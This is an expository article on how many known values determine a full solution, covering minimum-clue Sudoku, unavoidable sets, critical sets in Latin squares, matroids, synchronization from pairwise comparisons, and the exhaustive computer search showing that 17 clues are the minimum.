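# How many known facts fix a whole solution: matrix completion, minimum-clue puzzles and sparse verification

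## What it means for a few facts to fix the rest

Some problems have many unknown values linked by rules. Anyone who learns a few of the values can work out others, then use those to find more, sometimes until every value is known. This is how people solve a Sudoku, how a survey computes the positions of a hundred stations from measured distances and a few mapped landmarks, and how software fills in a table of film ratings from the small share that viewers supplied. How many values does one need at the start, which ones, and how can one tell that they are enough? The answers matter outside puzzles because checking a fact takes time or money, and a few well-chosen checks may establish many facts that nobody checked directly.

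The formal study is about fifty years old. According to *Critical Sets in Latin Squares and Associated Structures* (2026), Nelder defined critical sets in a 1977 note on Latin squares, which are square tables where every symbol occurs once in each row and once in each column. He asked for a formula for the smallest and largest sizes such a set can have. Later authors applied the idea to other structures under different names. In *Playing Sudoku on random 3-regular graphs* (2025), Dippel, Prałat and colleagues use the term "Sudoku set" and report that earlier work used "defining set" and "determining set".

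### A small example

A 4 by 4 Sudoku has sixteen cells, arranged in four rows, four columns and four two-by-two blocks. The cells are the unknowns. A *constraint* is a rule that limits which values several unknowns can take together. This puzzle has twelve constraints, one for each row, column and block, and each requires the digits 1 to 4 to appear exactly once. A *solution* gives every unknown a value and satisfies every constraint.

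The constraints reduce the number of ways to fill the cells from 4¹⁶, about 4.3 billion, to 288. *Shi Doku*, a page of notes by Sourendu Gupta of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, derives this number by hand. The top-left block can be filled in 24 ways. For each of these, there are 16 ways to fill the two neighbouring blocks, of which four leave no legal way to fill the last block and twelve leave exactly one. This gives 24 × 12 = 288 solutions.

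The constraints therefore eliminate most candidates but leave 288, and anchors have to eliminate the 287 wrong ones. An *anchor*, which puzzle makers call a clue, is an unknown whose true value someone has verified and supplies in advance. In the grid below, the four bold digits are anchors.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | **2** |
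| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | **3** |
| Row 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A solver who sees only the bold digits can recover the other twelve. Column 4 lacks a 1 and a 4, and row 1 already has a 1, so the 4 goes at the top and the 1 at the bottom. Column 1 lacks a 2 and a 3, and row 2 already has a 2, so the 3 goes in row 2 and the 2 in row 3. The top-left block now lacks a 2 and a 4. Row 1 already has a 4, so the 2 goes in row 1 and the 4 in row 2. The same reasoning places the 1 and the 3 in the bottom-left block, and each row then has a single gap in column 3.

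### The meeting test

In the top two rows of the grid, the 1s and 3s occupy four cells, all in columns 1 and 3. Swapping the 1s and 3s in those cells gives a different valid grid, because every row, column and block still holds the digits 1 to 4. If a puzzle gives no clue in any of the four cells, both grids remain possible. The four cells form an *unavoidable set*, which is a set of unknowns whose values can change together to give another solution while all other unknowns keep theirs. The name comes from Sudoku research. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2013), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, used such sets in the computer search that established 17 as the minimum number of clues for ordinary Sudoku. In research on Latin squares, the same object is called a *trade*.

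A set of anchors taken from the true solution determines that solution if and only if it contains at least one member of every unavoidable set.

The anchors determine the solution exactly when they include at least one unknown from every unavoidable set. If they miss an unavoidable set, changing the values in that set produces a second solution that agrees with the true one on every anchor. Conversely, if the anchors do not determine the solution, some other solution agrees with the true one on every anchor, and the unknowns where the two solutions differ form an unavoidable set that the anchors miss.

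The proof applies beyond Sudoku to any unknowns and any constraints, including unknowns that range over real numbers, such as the coordinates of a sensor. The condition is difficult to apply because it must hold for every unavoidable set. Each rival solution contributes a set of differences, so the 4 by 4 grid has up to 287 unavoidable sets and an ordinary 9 by 9 grid may have more than 10²¹.

Clues can meet all the obvious unavoidable sets and still not fix the grid. The grid above has eight unavoidable sets of four cells, and the four cells on its main diagonal, from top left to bottom right, meet all eight. Those diagonal cells hold 1, 4, 4 and 1, so the 2s and 3s can trade places throughout the grid without changing them. The eight cells that hold a 2 or a 3 form a larger unavoidable set, which the diagonal misses. Puskar (2016), in *An Exploration of the Minimum Clue Sudoku Problem*,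 proved that diagonal clues alone never fix a 4 by 4 grid. She reflects the grid across its diagonal, which turns rows into columns. The reflected grid obeys the rules and keeps the diagonal, but it differs from the original because the two cells on either side of the diagonal in the top-left block hold different digits and change places.

The test also gives lower bounds. In the top two rows of the example, the 1s and 3s form one unavoidable set and the 2s and 4s another. The bottom two rows contain a second such pair. These four sets share no cells, so it takes at least four anchors to meet them all. According to TIFR, there are only two types of 4 by 4 grid, where two grids are of the same type if relabelling digits and rearranging the board in ways that respect the rules turns one into the other. Exchanging the 1s and 3s in the bottom two rows of the example gives a grid of the second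 type, and the same four sets are unavoidable there, so every 4 by 4 Sudoku needs at least four clues.

### Minimal and minimum

A *defining set* is a set of anchors that only one solution fits. The whole grid is a trivial defining set. A *critical set* is a defining set in which removing any single anchor allows a second solution. A *smallest defining set* has as few anchors as any defining set of that solution. Every smallest defining set is critical, but a critical set need not be a smallest one. In mathematical usage, a critical set is "minimal" and a smallest defining set is "minimum".

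Five other clues also determine the example grid: the 1 and the 4 at the ends of row 1, the 3 at the left of row 2, the 3 at the right of row 3, and the 2 in row 4. This set has one more clue than the bold set, but none of its clues is redundant, because each is the only one of the five in some unavoidable set. Without the 1, for instance, the 1s and 2s in the left two columns could trade places between rows 1 and 3.

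Bean's *Critical sets in the elementary abelian 2- and 3- groups* states that a set of entries in a Latin square is critical exactly when it meets every trade and each of its entries is the only one in the set that belongs to some trade. The second condition guarantees only that no single entry can be removed from the set without allowing another solution. A different, smaller critical set may still exist in the same square.

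Even on this tiny board, most critical sets are larger than the minimum. By TIFR's enumeration, the example grid has 12 critical sets of four clues, 256 of five and 16 of six. Deleting clues from the full grid one at a time, for as long as the solution stays unique, always leads to a critical set, but that set may well have five or six clues. Finding the minimum requires a search over all possible sets. Bean writes this as an optimisation problem in which each cell has a variable that equals 1 if the cell is an anchor and 0 if not. The goal is to minimise the sum of all the variables while keeping the sum over every trade at least 1.

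"The minimum number of clues" is also ambiguous. It can mean the fewest clues that fix one particular solution, or the number needed for the solution that requires the fewest. For 4 by 4 Sudoku both numbers are four. For ordinary Sudoku they can differ. Some grids have a defining set of 17 clues, but Eppstein and Zhang (2026), in *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues*, constructed others that require at least 18.

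### Who chooses the anchors

The size of the smallest defining set is the number of clues needed by a puzzle maker, who knows the finished grid and can choose the most informative cells to reveal. On the 4 by 4 board, that number is four for each of the 288 possible grids. Dippel and colleagues note a link between this number and the *teaching dimension* in learning theory, which concerns how many examples a teacher who knows the answer must show a student. Few people who need anchors already know the whole solution.

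Fixing a grid takes many more cells if they are chosen at random. Only 12 of the 1,820 ways to choose four cells out of sixteen fix the example grid. The shares below follow from TIFR's counts of all defining sets for the two types of grid.

| Clues chosen at random | Share that fix the example grid | Share that fix the other type |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| 6 | 27.6% | 53.9% |
| 8 | 70.4% | 84.6% |
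| 10 | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

For the example grid, it takes seven random clues to reach an even chance of a unique solution. Thirteen are needed to guarantee one, because every unavoidable set is too large to fit in the three cells left blank. The same reasoning applies to the ordinary board, where *How Many Clues To Give?* (2023) notes that 77 clues can leave more than one solution but any 78 leave just one. The number of clues needed on that 81-cell board therefore ranges from 17 with the best choice of cells to 78 with the worst. Random choice is still a natural assumption for some data, and the standard guarantees for recovering low-rank matrices depend on it.

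A learner does not know the grid as the puzzle maker does, but instead of receiving cells at random, she can choose each cell to ask about after seeing the previous answers. Each answer is one of four digits, so four questions can separate at most 4⁴ = 256 grids, fewer than the 288 that exist. Whatever strategy she uses, she will need a fifth question for some grid that a puzzle maker could have conveyed in four clues. Her disadvantage is small here, and how much it grows in larger problems depends on how much the early answers reveal about which cells to ask about next.

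Often nobody chooses which values are known. A landmark is on the map because it stands on a hill, and viewers rate the films they expected to like. Anchors that arise this way can be worse than randomly chosen ones, because whatever makes a value available may also be related to the value itself. Suppose a printing fault drops every 2 and every 3 from the example grid. The eight remaining anchors cover half the board and are twice the minimum, but they don't fix the solution, because the 2s and 3s can be swapped as before. Eight random clues would have fixed the grid about seven times in ten, so the number of anchors means little without knowing how they were selected.

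### One solution and the true solution

A solver can show that there is only one solution using just the anchors and the constraints. For that solution to be true, the anchors must also be correct and the true values must obey the constraints. If both conditions hold, the true values are a solution that fits the anchors, so they must be the only one.

If the bottom-left anchor in the example grid is misreported as 3 instead of 4 and the other three anchors stay the same, the puzzle still has exactly one solution. Four of that solution's sixteen cells are wrong: the 3s and 4s in the left two columns of rows 2 and 4. Those cells form an unavoidable set. The misreported anchor was the only one in that set, so no other anchor could contradict the error.

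With extra anchors, a false anchor can produce a contradiction. Bean and Cavenagh (2026), in *Defining sets which intersect each Latin trade at least twice*, call a defining set *k-strong* if it meets every trade at least k times, or equivalently if it remains a defining set after losing any k − 1 entries. With a 2-strong set, a single false anchor leaves no solution, because a solution that fitted it would differ from the true one at only one anchor, and every other solution differs at two or more. The solver learns that there is an error but not which anchor is false. The example grid would need at least eight anchors instead of four, since the set has to meet each of the four separate unavoidable sets twice.

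False constraints do similar damage even when every anchor is correct. Suppose the true table obeys the row and column rules but not the block rule. Four tables then fit the bold clues, but a solver who wrongly imposes the block rule finds only one and has no reason to doubt it. If the true table has rows 1324, 3142, 2413 and 4231, all eight cells in the middle two columns of that solution are wrong. Here too, one more anchor would help, even though it isn't needed for uniqueness. A fifth true value from any of those eight cells contradicts the other four under the block rule, which shows the solver that one of the premises is false.

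## Connected components and the facts no anchor reaches

Critical sets of the same 4 by 4 grid can have four, five or six clues, so finding the smallest takes a search. This difficulty disappears when the constraints are linear, meaning that each one sets a sum of multiples of the unknowns equal to a fixed number, as in x + 2y = 7.

Take a firm with two shops. The unknowns are sales in the north shop (N), sales in the south shop (S), total sales (T), costs (C) and profit (P). Three equations link them:

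- N + S = T
- C = 0.6 × T
- P = T − C

Anyone who knows N and S can compute the other three values. A single anchor is never enough, because N alone leaves S open, and T alone leaves open how the two shops divided the total. Of the ten possible pairs of values, seven determine all five. The other three pairs are drawn from T, C and P. Any one of these values already gives the other two, so even knowing all three leaves N and S open.

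Every critical set in this example has exactly two anchors, which is the number of unknowns minus the number of independent equations. In general, if the solutions of a linear system form a space of dimension k, every critical set has exactly k anchors. To see why, we call a set of unknowns independent if none of them can be computed from the others. If one independent set is smaller than another, we can add some member of the larger set to the smaller one and keep it independent. A critical set is an independent set that becomes dependent when any other unknown is added, so all critical sets have the same size.

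Structures with this exchange property are called *matroids*, and their largest independent sets are called *bases*. According to *Matroid Theory and Storage Codes* (Freij-Hollanti, Hollanti and Westerbäck, 2017), Whitney introduced matroids in 1935 to describe linear dependence in purely combinatorial terms. In practice, the exchange property means that someone who discards redundant anchors in any order always ends with the minimum number.

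The minimum is also the same whichever solution is true. The difference between two solutions of the same linear equations satisfies those equations with every right-hand side set to zero, so the possible differences, and hence the unavoidable sets, do not depend on the true values. Freij-Hollanti and colleagues give an example with nine storage machines that hold combinations of four files a, b, c and d, in arithmetic modulo 3. Machines 1 to 4 hold one file each, machine 6 holds a + c, machine 8 holds a + 2b + d, and machine 9 holds a + 2b + 2d. Changing d alters only machines 4, 8 and 9, whatever the files contain, so any set of machines that recovers everything must include one of those three. Machines 1, 2, 6 and 8 are enough to recover all four files, but machines 1, 2, 8 and 9 are not, because none of them holds a combination that includes c.

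### One anchor per component

Many linear problems consist only of comparisons. A surveyor may know that one peak is 40 metres higher than another without knowing either height. An investigator may know that two claims have the same truth value, or opposite ones, without knowing which is true. We can draw each unknown as a point and each comparison as a line between two points. A *component* is a group of unknowns linked to one another by chains of comparisons and to nothing outside the group.

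Raising every peak in a component by ten metres changes none of the measured differences, and switching every claim in a component between true and false preserves every "same" and "opposite". Comparisons alone therefore cannot fix any value, but one anchor can fix a whole component, because the other members' values can be worked out from it by following the links. The smallest number of anchors needed to fix every value equals the number of components.

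The table shows twelve claims, A to L, in four components. The symbol = means two claims have the same truth value, and ≠ means they have opposite truth values.

| Component | Links | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | A = B, B ≠ C, C = D, A ≠ E | A, B true; C, D, E false | A, B false; C, D, E true |
| F, G, H, I | F ≠ G, G ≠ H, H = I | F, H, I true; G false | F, H, I false; G true |
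| J, K | J = K | both true | both false |
| L | none | true | false |

The eight links reduce 4,096 possible assignments to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Verifying A, F, J and L fixes all twelve claims, and so does verifying C, I, K and L. Any four claims are enough if they include one from each component, which is true of 40 of the 495 possible sets of four. Verifying all eleven claims from A to K still leaves L unknown. If A is the only anchor in its component and its reported value is wrong, all five claims in the component come out wrong and, as with the misreported Sudoku clue, nothing reveals the error. Sorting a language model's claims only by which ones agree could likewise label the true claims false and the false ones true.

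The 16 solutions are counted by multiplying the number of solutions for each component, because any solution of one component can be combined with any solution of the others. For the same reason, a new constraint inside one component cannot narrow down the solutions of another. Adding D = E to the table rules out nothing, since both solutions of the first component already satisfy it. It can expose an error in the other links, but only in those among the same five claims.

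A link between components does reduce the number of anchors needed. If the investigator learns that E and F have opposite values, this rules out half of the sixteen solutions and merges the first two components, so A, J and L are enough. Each link between separate components removes the need for exactly one anchor. Three links would join all twelve claims, but one anchor would still be needed however many comparisons were added, because reversing all twelve claims preserves every comparison.

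An anchor can be seen as a comparison with something whose value is known, as a height is a comparison with sea level. On this view, twelve unknowns always need twelve independent facts, such as eight links and four anchors, or eleven links and one anchor. In practice, the choice depends on whether a bridge or an anchor is easier to obtain. If links arise at random, isolated unknowns like L tend to be the last to join.

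Labour economists meet this problem when they split wages into a part due to the worker and a part due to the firm. Adding the same amount to every worker's part and subtracting it from every firm's part leaves all predicted wages unchanged. Workers who change employers link firms. If no chain of such moves connects two groups of firms, economists cannot tell from wages which group pays the same worker more. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, note that each component needs its own normalization, a convention that sets its overall level. Unlike an anchor, this convention is not a known fact, so it can't support comparisons between components. Analysts typically keep only the largest component.

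### Synchronization

*Synchronization* is the recovery of unknown values from comparisons between pairs, usually with errors. The unknowns may be the settings of clocks in a network, the orientations of objects, or signs that are each +1 or −1. Mathematicians treat all of these as elements of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. A comparison between unknowns gᵢ and gⱼ then has the form

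gᵢⱼ = gᵢ gⱼ⁻¹.

Replacing every gᵢ by gᵢh, with the same h throughout, leaves each comparison unchanged, because gᵢh(gⱼh)⁻¹ = gᵢhh⁻¹gⱼ⁻¹ = gᵢⱼ. For example, h can be a common time shift for clocks, a common rotation for orientations, or a reversal of all the signs. This freedom to choose h is the *global symmetry* of the problem. Measuring more pairs cannot remove it, because the calculation holds for every pair. One anchor per component removes it if the anchor gives the full group element. In three dimensions, for example, the anchor must give an object's complete orientation, not just the direction of one axis. Nonzero ratios follow the same rule, so connectivity also determines whether the known entries fix the rest of a table in which each entry is a row factor times a column factor.

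*Angular Synchronization by Eigenvectors and Semidefinite Programming* (Singer, 2009) studies unknown angles with measured offsets between some pairs. When the offsets are exact, the angles can be recovered up to a common rotation if and only if the graph whose links are the measured pairs is connected. The method is to add up the offsets along a spanning tree, which is a set of links that joins all the points without forming a loop.

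When links can be wrong, this method quickly becomes unreliable as distance from the anchor grows. Suppose each "same or opposite" link has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. A claim one link from the anchor is then inferred correctly 95% of the time. At ten links, the inference is correct only if an even number of the links are wrong, which has probability (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 67%. At twenty links the probability is 56%, close to chance. *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements* (2009) analyses the corresponding problem for real-valued unknowns with a single reference, and there the structure of the graph determines how error grows with distance. One anchor per component is therefore the right number when comparisons are exact, but with noise it may leave distant values almost undetermined.

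Extra links inside a component are now useful, because loops give independent routes to the same value. The three offsets around a triangle of correct measurements, for instance, must add up to zero or a whole number of turns. Singer's method uses all the loops at once. It places each measured offset in a matrix as a point on the unit circle, computes the matrix's leading eigenvector, and reads the angles from the eigenvector's entries. Correct measurements reinforce one another, so their combined effect grows in proportion to their number. Random ones largely cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of their number. In one test with 400 angles and all 79,800 pairwise offsets, 90% of the offsets were random, and the method still recovered the angles, except for their common rotation, in under a second on a laptop.

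Signs behave the same way. Cucuringu (2015), in *Synchronization over Z_2 and community detection in multiplex signed networks with constraints*, applied synchronization to roll-call votes in the US Congress from 1927 to 2009, using the similarity of two senators' voting records as noisy evidence of whether they shared a party. Such comparisons can separate the senators into two camps, but labeling the camps requires knowing a senator's party. When no anchors are available, Cucuringu fixes the sign of one node arbitrarily and accepts that the whole answer may be reversed. The first anchor removes this symmetry, and he points out that additional anchors improve accuracy when comparisons are noisy.

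Later work has focused on how much noise a practical method can tolerate. *Benign landscapes for synchronization on spheres via normalized Laplacian matrices* (2025) considers a relaxation that lets each sign vary over a circle during the computation. It proves that, for several random models, this is enough for exact recovery in large problems, up to the limit that applies to any method. This is a strong result about errors, but it doesn't help with a disconnected graph, where global synchronization is impossible, as *Nonconvex landscapes for Z_2 synchronization and graph clustering are benign* (2024) observes.

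A single bridge between two large groups is also less useful than the exact count suggests, because any error in it shifts one whole group relative to the other. Jochmans and Weidner examined a network of North Carolina elementary school teachers that was connected, but only weakly. In a simple model, the usual formulas understated the standard errors of the teachers' effects by about 40% on average.

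### One-way implications

In the comparisons so far, knowing the value of either unknown fixes the other. Much ordinary knowledge is weaker. For example, if A is "the bridge is closed to all traffic" and B is "the bridge is closed to lorries", then A implies B. This rules out only the case where A is true and B is false, leaving three possible cases.

| A | B | Smallest set of anchors that fixes both |
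|---|---|---|
| true | true | A |
| false | false | B |
| false | true | A and B |

Learning that A is true settles B, but learning that A is false leaves B open, since the bridge may or may not be closed to lorries. No system of linear equations over two truth values has exactly these three solutions, because the number of solutions to such a system is always zero or a power of two. The number of anchors needed now depends on which of the three solutions is true.

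This dependence can be extreme. Suppose one claim implies each of ten others and there are no other constraints. If the first claim is true, verifying it fixes all eleven. If it is false and the ten others are true, all eleven need anchors, because any one of them could change on its own without breaking an implication. The graph is connected in both cases. Of the 2,048 possible assignments, the ten implications allow 1,025, while ten "same" links in their place would allow two.

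In a network of implications without cycles, the anchors are the true claims that no other true claim implies and the false claims that imply no other false claim. Any one of these could change its truth value without changing any other claim's, so all must be verified, and together they determine the rest. Each solution therefore has exactly one critical set. Linear constraints usually allow many critical sets, but all have the same size and remain valid whichever solution is true.

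Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2017), in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points*, study these borderline cases, which they call extremal points, for rules that turn several yes-or-no inputs into one verdict. Such a rule might accept or reject applicants based on ten qualifications, where gaining a qualification never turns acceptance into rejection. There are 1,024 possible applicants, each with an unknown verdict. If the rule requires all ten qualifications, eleven verdicts determine the rest: the acceptance of the applicant who has all ten and the rejection of each applicant who lacks exactly one. If it requires any five, the number rises to 462, one for each of the 252 applicants with exactly five qualifications and the 210 with exactly four.

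More constraints can reduce these numbers. Lozin and colleagues assume that the rule gives each qualification a weight and accepts applicants whose total exceeds a cut-off. They construct such a rule on ten qualifications with 19 borderline cases, 11 of which are enough to determine the rule under that assumption. Every rule of this kind on ten qualifications needs at least 11.

Components still give a lower bound for constraints of any type, since a component with more than one solution needs at least one anchor. The bound can be very loose. In Sudoku, all 81 cells belong to a single component, so the bound is only one clue, yet one clue leaves more than 10²⁰ possible grids. Linked cells only have to differ, so a clue removes just one of the nine options from each cell linked to it. If there were only two symbols, one clue would fix all of those cells, because each would have to hold the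 other symbol.

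## Why Sudoku needs at least seventeen clues

An ordinary Sudoku needs at least eight clues to have a unique solution, a better lower bound than the single clue that comes from counting components. With only seven clues, at least two digits, say 4 and 9, appear in no clue. Swapping all the 4s and 9s in any solution changes no clue and leaves all nine digits in every row, column and block, so it gives a second solution.

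For any two digits, the eighteen cells that hold them form an unavoidable set, which gives 36 sets, one for each pair. Clues pass the meeting test on all 36 exactly when they show at least eight different digits. The swapping argument therefore proves that a puzzle needs at least eight clues, but it cannot prove a higher minimum.

Pure mathematics had got almost no further by 2013. McGuire and colleagues, who settled the question by computer, reported that a general proof that eight clues are too few was still lacking. The proof is easy, they note, for grids with certain patterns. Suppose that in the top three rows all the 1s, 2s and 3s lie in three columns, one from each block:

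| | Column in left block | Column in middle block | Column in right block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

These nine cells need at least two clues, because with only one, the other two digits in them could swap places. If the whole puzzle has only eight clues, each must show a different digit, so two clues in these cells, say a 1 and a 2, are the only 1 and 2 among the clues. Swapping the 1s and 2s in the bottom six rows then gives a second solution.

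In 2008 a 17-year-old entered Germany's national science competition for schools with a proof that sixteen clues are never enough. The mathematician Sascha Kurz found a gap in it that is probably very difficult to repair. Computer searches had more success, and by spring 2008 a team at the University of Graz had ruled out puzzles with eleven clues by spreading the search over many machines.

### Why sixteen looked impossible

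Long before the proof, puzzle hunters had good reason to think 17 was the minimum. The mathematician Gordon Royle had collected 49,151 puzzles with 17 clues, none of which could be turned into another by relabelling the digits or rearranging the grid, and nobody had found one with 16. In The Conversation's *Good at Sudoku*, Royle recalls that new puzzles had become rare and that he was convinced his list was nearly complete. He still thought it would be too difficult to prove that no 16-clue puzzle existed.

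His list gives some evidence that no 16-clue puzzle exists. A 16-clue puzzle leaves 65 cells blank. Adding the correct digit in any of them gives a 17-clue puzzle with the same solution, so a grid with one 16-clue puzzle must have at least 65 puzzles with 17 clues. The largest number known for any grid was 29, and the next four grids had 20, 14, 12 and 11. If a 16-clue puzzle existed, the list must have missed at least 36 of the 17-clue puzzles for its grid.

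One correspondent sent Royle 700 puzzles with seventeen clues, of which only 33 were new to him. Ed Russell, another Sudoku researcher, treated both collections as random samples and estimated that about 34,550 such puzzles existed, when Royle had about 33,000. Royle's list later grew well past that estimate. Two collections can overlap heavily because they include nearly all the puzzles, or because both collectors' methods favour the same ones.

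A random sample of grids gave better evidence about whether Royle's list was complete. McGuire and colleagues picked one grid in every 5,000, searched each for 17-clue puzzles and found some in nine grids. The puzzles on the list have 46,294 different solutions, so if the list were complete, the sample should contain about 9.3 such grids. But a count as small as nine leaves a wide 95% interval for the total, from about 21,000 to 85,000 grids, so the list could still have been missing many.

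A numerical pattern also suggested 17. For a board with n rows, the pattern counts how many factors the product n × (n + 2) × (n + 4) × … needs to exceed the number of completed grids. The 4 by 4 board has 288 completed grids. Three factors give 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, which is too small, and four give 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 1,920, so the count is four, which is also the minimum number of clues. The count matches the minimum on the 6 by 6 board (8) and the 8 by 8 board (14) too, and for the ordinary board it is 17. But with only four boards and no explanation, the pattern may be a coincidence.

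### Reducing the number of grids

The proof is an exhaustive search of the completed grids for a 16-clue puzzle. There are 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960 grids, or about 6.67 × 10²¹, but most are relabelled or rearranged copies of others. The digits can be relabelled in 9! = 362,880 ways. We can also reorder the three bands of three rows, reorder the rows within each band, do the same with columns, and reflect the grid across its diagonal, which gives 6⁴ × 6⁴ × 2 = 3,359,232 rearrangements. Relabelling or rearranging a 16-clue puzzle for one grid gives a 16-clue puzzle for an equivalent grid, so the search needs only one grid from each set of equivalent grids.

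Dividing the number of grids by the number of ways to relabel and rearrange a grid gives about 5,472,448,000. The true number of types is slightly higher, because some grids are symmetric and have fewer distinct copies. In 2006, Russell and Frazer Jarvis calculated that there are 5,472,730,538 types.

The search needed the grids themselves as well as their number. Glenn Fowler had written a program that lists one representative of each type, and he compressed the list to under six gigabytes. The representative is the grid that comes first when all grids of its type are sorted as strings of digits. McGuire and colleagues checked that every grid on the list was the first of its type and that no grid appeared twice, so no two entries were of the same type. Since the list had as many entries as there are types, no type was missing.

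### Searching one grid

There are about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose sixteen cells out of 81. The solver that the team used could test a little over 50,000 candidate puzzles per second, so trying every choice for a single grid would have taken it about 20,000 years. Their program, called *checker*, replaces this with three steps:

1. List the grid's unavoidable sets of up to twelve cells.
2. Enumerate every choice of sixteen cells that includes at least one cell from each listed set.
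3. Run each of these candidates through a solver to see whether it has a second solution.

The paper illustrates unavoidable sets with a grid whose top three rows are as follows.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | C7 | C8 | C9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **9** | 3 | 7 | 8 | **5** | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Row 2 | **5** | 6 | 2 | 1 | **9** | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

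Exchanging the 5s and 9s in the four bold cells gives another valid grid, so any puzzle for this grid needs a clue in at least one of those cells. The same grid has a six-cell example in rows 4 to 6, where column 6 contains 7, 2, 1 and column 8 contains 1, 7, 2. Swapping the two columns in those rows leaves the same digits in every row, column and block.

*checker* finds these sets by comparing each grid with 525 basic patterns that Russell compiled, in all the positions the rearrangements allow. A typical grid has about 360 unavoidable sets of up to twelve cells, though some have fewer than 200 and others as many as 500.

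This list omits many larger unavoidable sets, but the search still finds every puzzle with only one solution. Such a puzzle has a clue in every unavoidable set, including the listed ones, so step 2 will find it. Step 2 also finds false candidates, which have a clue in every listed set but none in some larger set, and step 3 removes these. The search would be correct with any list of genuine unavoidable sets, though with an empty list it would have to test all 3.4 × 10¹⁶ choices. The length of the list affects only the running time, and the search was fastest with sets of up to twelve cells.

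Step 2 takes about 95% of the time. The program picks an unavoidable set that has no clue yet and tries each of its cells as the next clue. For each choice, it repeats this with another set that has no clue, until it has chosen sixteen cells. If every listed set has a clue before then, it tries every way of placing the remaining clues. Starting with small sets limits the number of branches, because a four-cell set creates only four.

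This task of choosing a few elements so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them is called the *hitting set problem*. It also arises in software testing and in the search for drug combinations. Approximate methods exist, but they might miss a solution, so they cannot prove that none exists.

### What made the search feasible

The simple version of step 2 repeats a lot of work. Suppose the first three unavoidable sets are {A, B, C, D}, {A, E, F, G} and {B, H, I, J}. If the program starts with A, the first two sets have a clue, so it turns to the third and may choose B. If it starts with B, the first and third sets have a clue, so it turns to the second and may choose A. Both paths lead to the choice of A and B, so the program searches the same puzzles twice.

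The program excludes A from every branch that starts with B, because the branch that starts with A has already covered all puzzles that contain A. Likewise, a branch that starts with C excludes both A and B. These exclusions don't lose any puzzles. Whenever the program branches on a set, a valid puzzle has at least one clue in that set, and the branch for the earliest of those clues excludes none of the puzzle's clues.

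The program saved the most computation by abandoning hopeless branches early. The four-cell and six-cell sets in the example above share no cells, so a single clue cannot fall in both. If fifteen clues have missed both sets, a sixteenth would still leave at least one set without a clue, so the program can stop without trying any. Likewise, it can stop after fourteen clues if three disjoint sets remain without a clue, after thirteen if four remain, and after twelve if five remain. The earlier lower bound of four clues for a 4 by 4 Sudoku also relied on counting disjoint sets, but here the program counts only those that do not yet contain a clue.

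Finding disjoint sets takes time too, so *checker* does it once, before choosing clues. It stores up to 32,768 groups of four disjoint sets, along with groups of two, three and five, and marks off each group when a clue falls in it. Lin and Wu (2010), in *Solving the Minimum Sudoku Problem*, had published a similar idea and added it to the original *checker*. Their version searches for disjoint sets repeatedly as it runs, and McGuire and colleagues think this is probably why it is slower than their own.

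| Program | Average time per grid | Estimated or actual time for all grids, in processor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Original *checker*, 2006 | about 30 minutes | about 311,000 (estimate) |
| Version by Lin and Wu, 2010 | 13.9 seconds | about 2,400 (estimate) |
| New *checker*, 2011 | 3.6 seconds in its final version | about 800 (actual) |

The new program ran from January to December 2011 on a cluster at the Irish Centre for High-End Computing and used about 7.1 million core hours. It found no 16-clue puzzle.

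### How far the computation can be trusted

A search that finds nothing is hard to check, because a program that skips part of its work can also find nothing. McGuire and colleagues therefore looked for ways *checker* might miss a real puzzle.

If a set were wrongly listed as unavoidable, step 2 would discard good puzzles that had no clue in it. To rule this out, the program cleared the cells of each listed set and used the solver to confirm that the remaining digits allowed more than one solution. The solver might also have rejected a good puzzle, so the program kept the first two solutions for every candidate it tested and checked that they were valid and different. Two different valid solutions prove that a candidate lacks a unique solution, however the solver found them.

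An error in step 2 would be harder to detect, because there is nothing to inspect when the program fails to produce a candidate. The team tested this step by changing the program as little as possible so that it searched for 17-clue puzzles, then running it on every grid known to have one. It found all the known puzzles. This is strong evidence, because a faulty enumeration would probably have missed something in tens of thousands of cases. However, the test used a slightly different program from the 16-clue version, which the team replaced five times during the year to make it faster. They repeated the tests after each replacement.

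The other safeguard is a second search of all the grids. Lin and Wu's group in Taiwan began it in October 2010, using volunteers' computers, and had covered 26.5% of the grids when McGuire's team announced its result. The group continued, and according to the project's closing notice (sudoku@vtaiwan, 2013), the search ended on 5 September 2013 without finding a 16-clue puzzle. It had used about 3,300 core-years of computing from 4,378 contributors.

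The two searches are not fully independent. Lin and Wu built on the original *checker*, and both groups used the same strategy, searching one grid of each type. But McGuire's team had completely redesigned its own program, so a coding error could affect both searches only if it remained after the redesign or occurred separately in both programs. The shared strategy rests on proofs short enough to check by hand. It is very unlikely that both searches missed a 16-clue puzzle, and *The minimal hitting set generation problem*, a 2016 survey of hitting-set algorithms, treats the result as conclusive.

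### What the theorem says about individual grids

The search shows that for every completed grid, any choice of sixteen clues allows at least one other solution. Fewer clues can't work either, because adding correct clues to a smaller puzzle with a unique solution would give a 16-clue puzzle with a unique solution. Since 17-clue puzzles with unique solutions exist, 17 is the minimum over all grids.

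Every grid needs at least 17 clues, but very few can be fixed by exactly 17. The 46,294 solutions of Royle's puzzles are about one in 118,000 of all types of grid. Even the highest total consistent with the random sample would be less than one in 60,000. A puzzle maker who starts with her own grid will almost certainly need more than 17 clues, and mathematicians can prove without a computer that some grids need at least 18.

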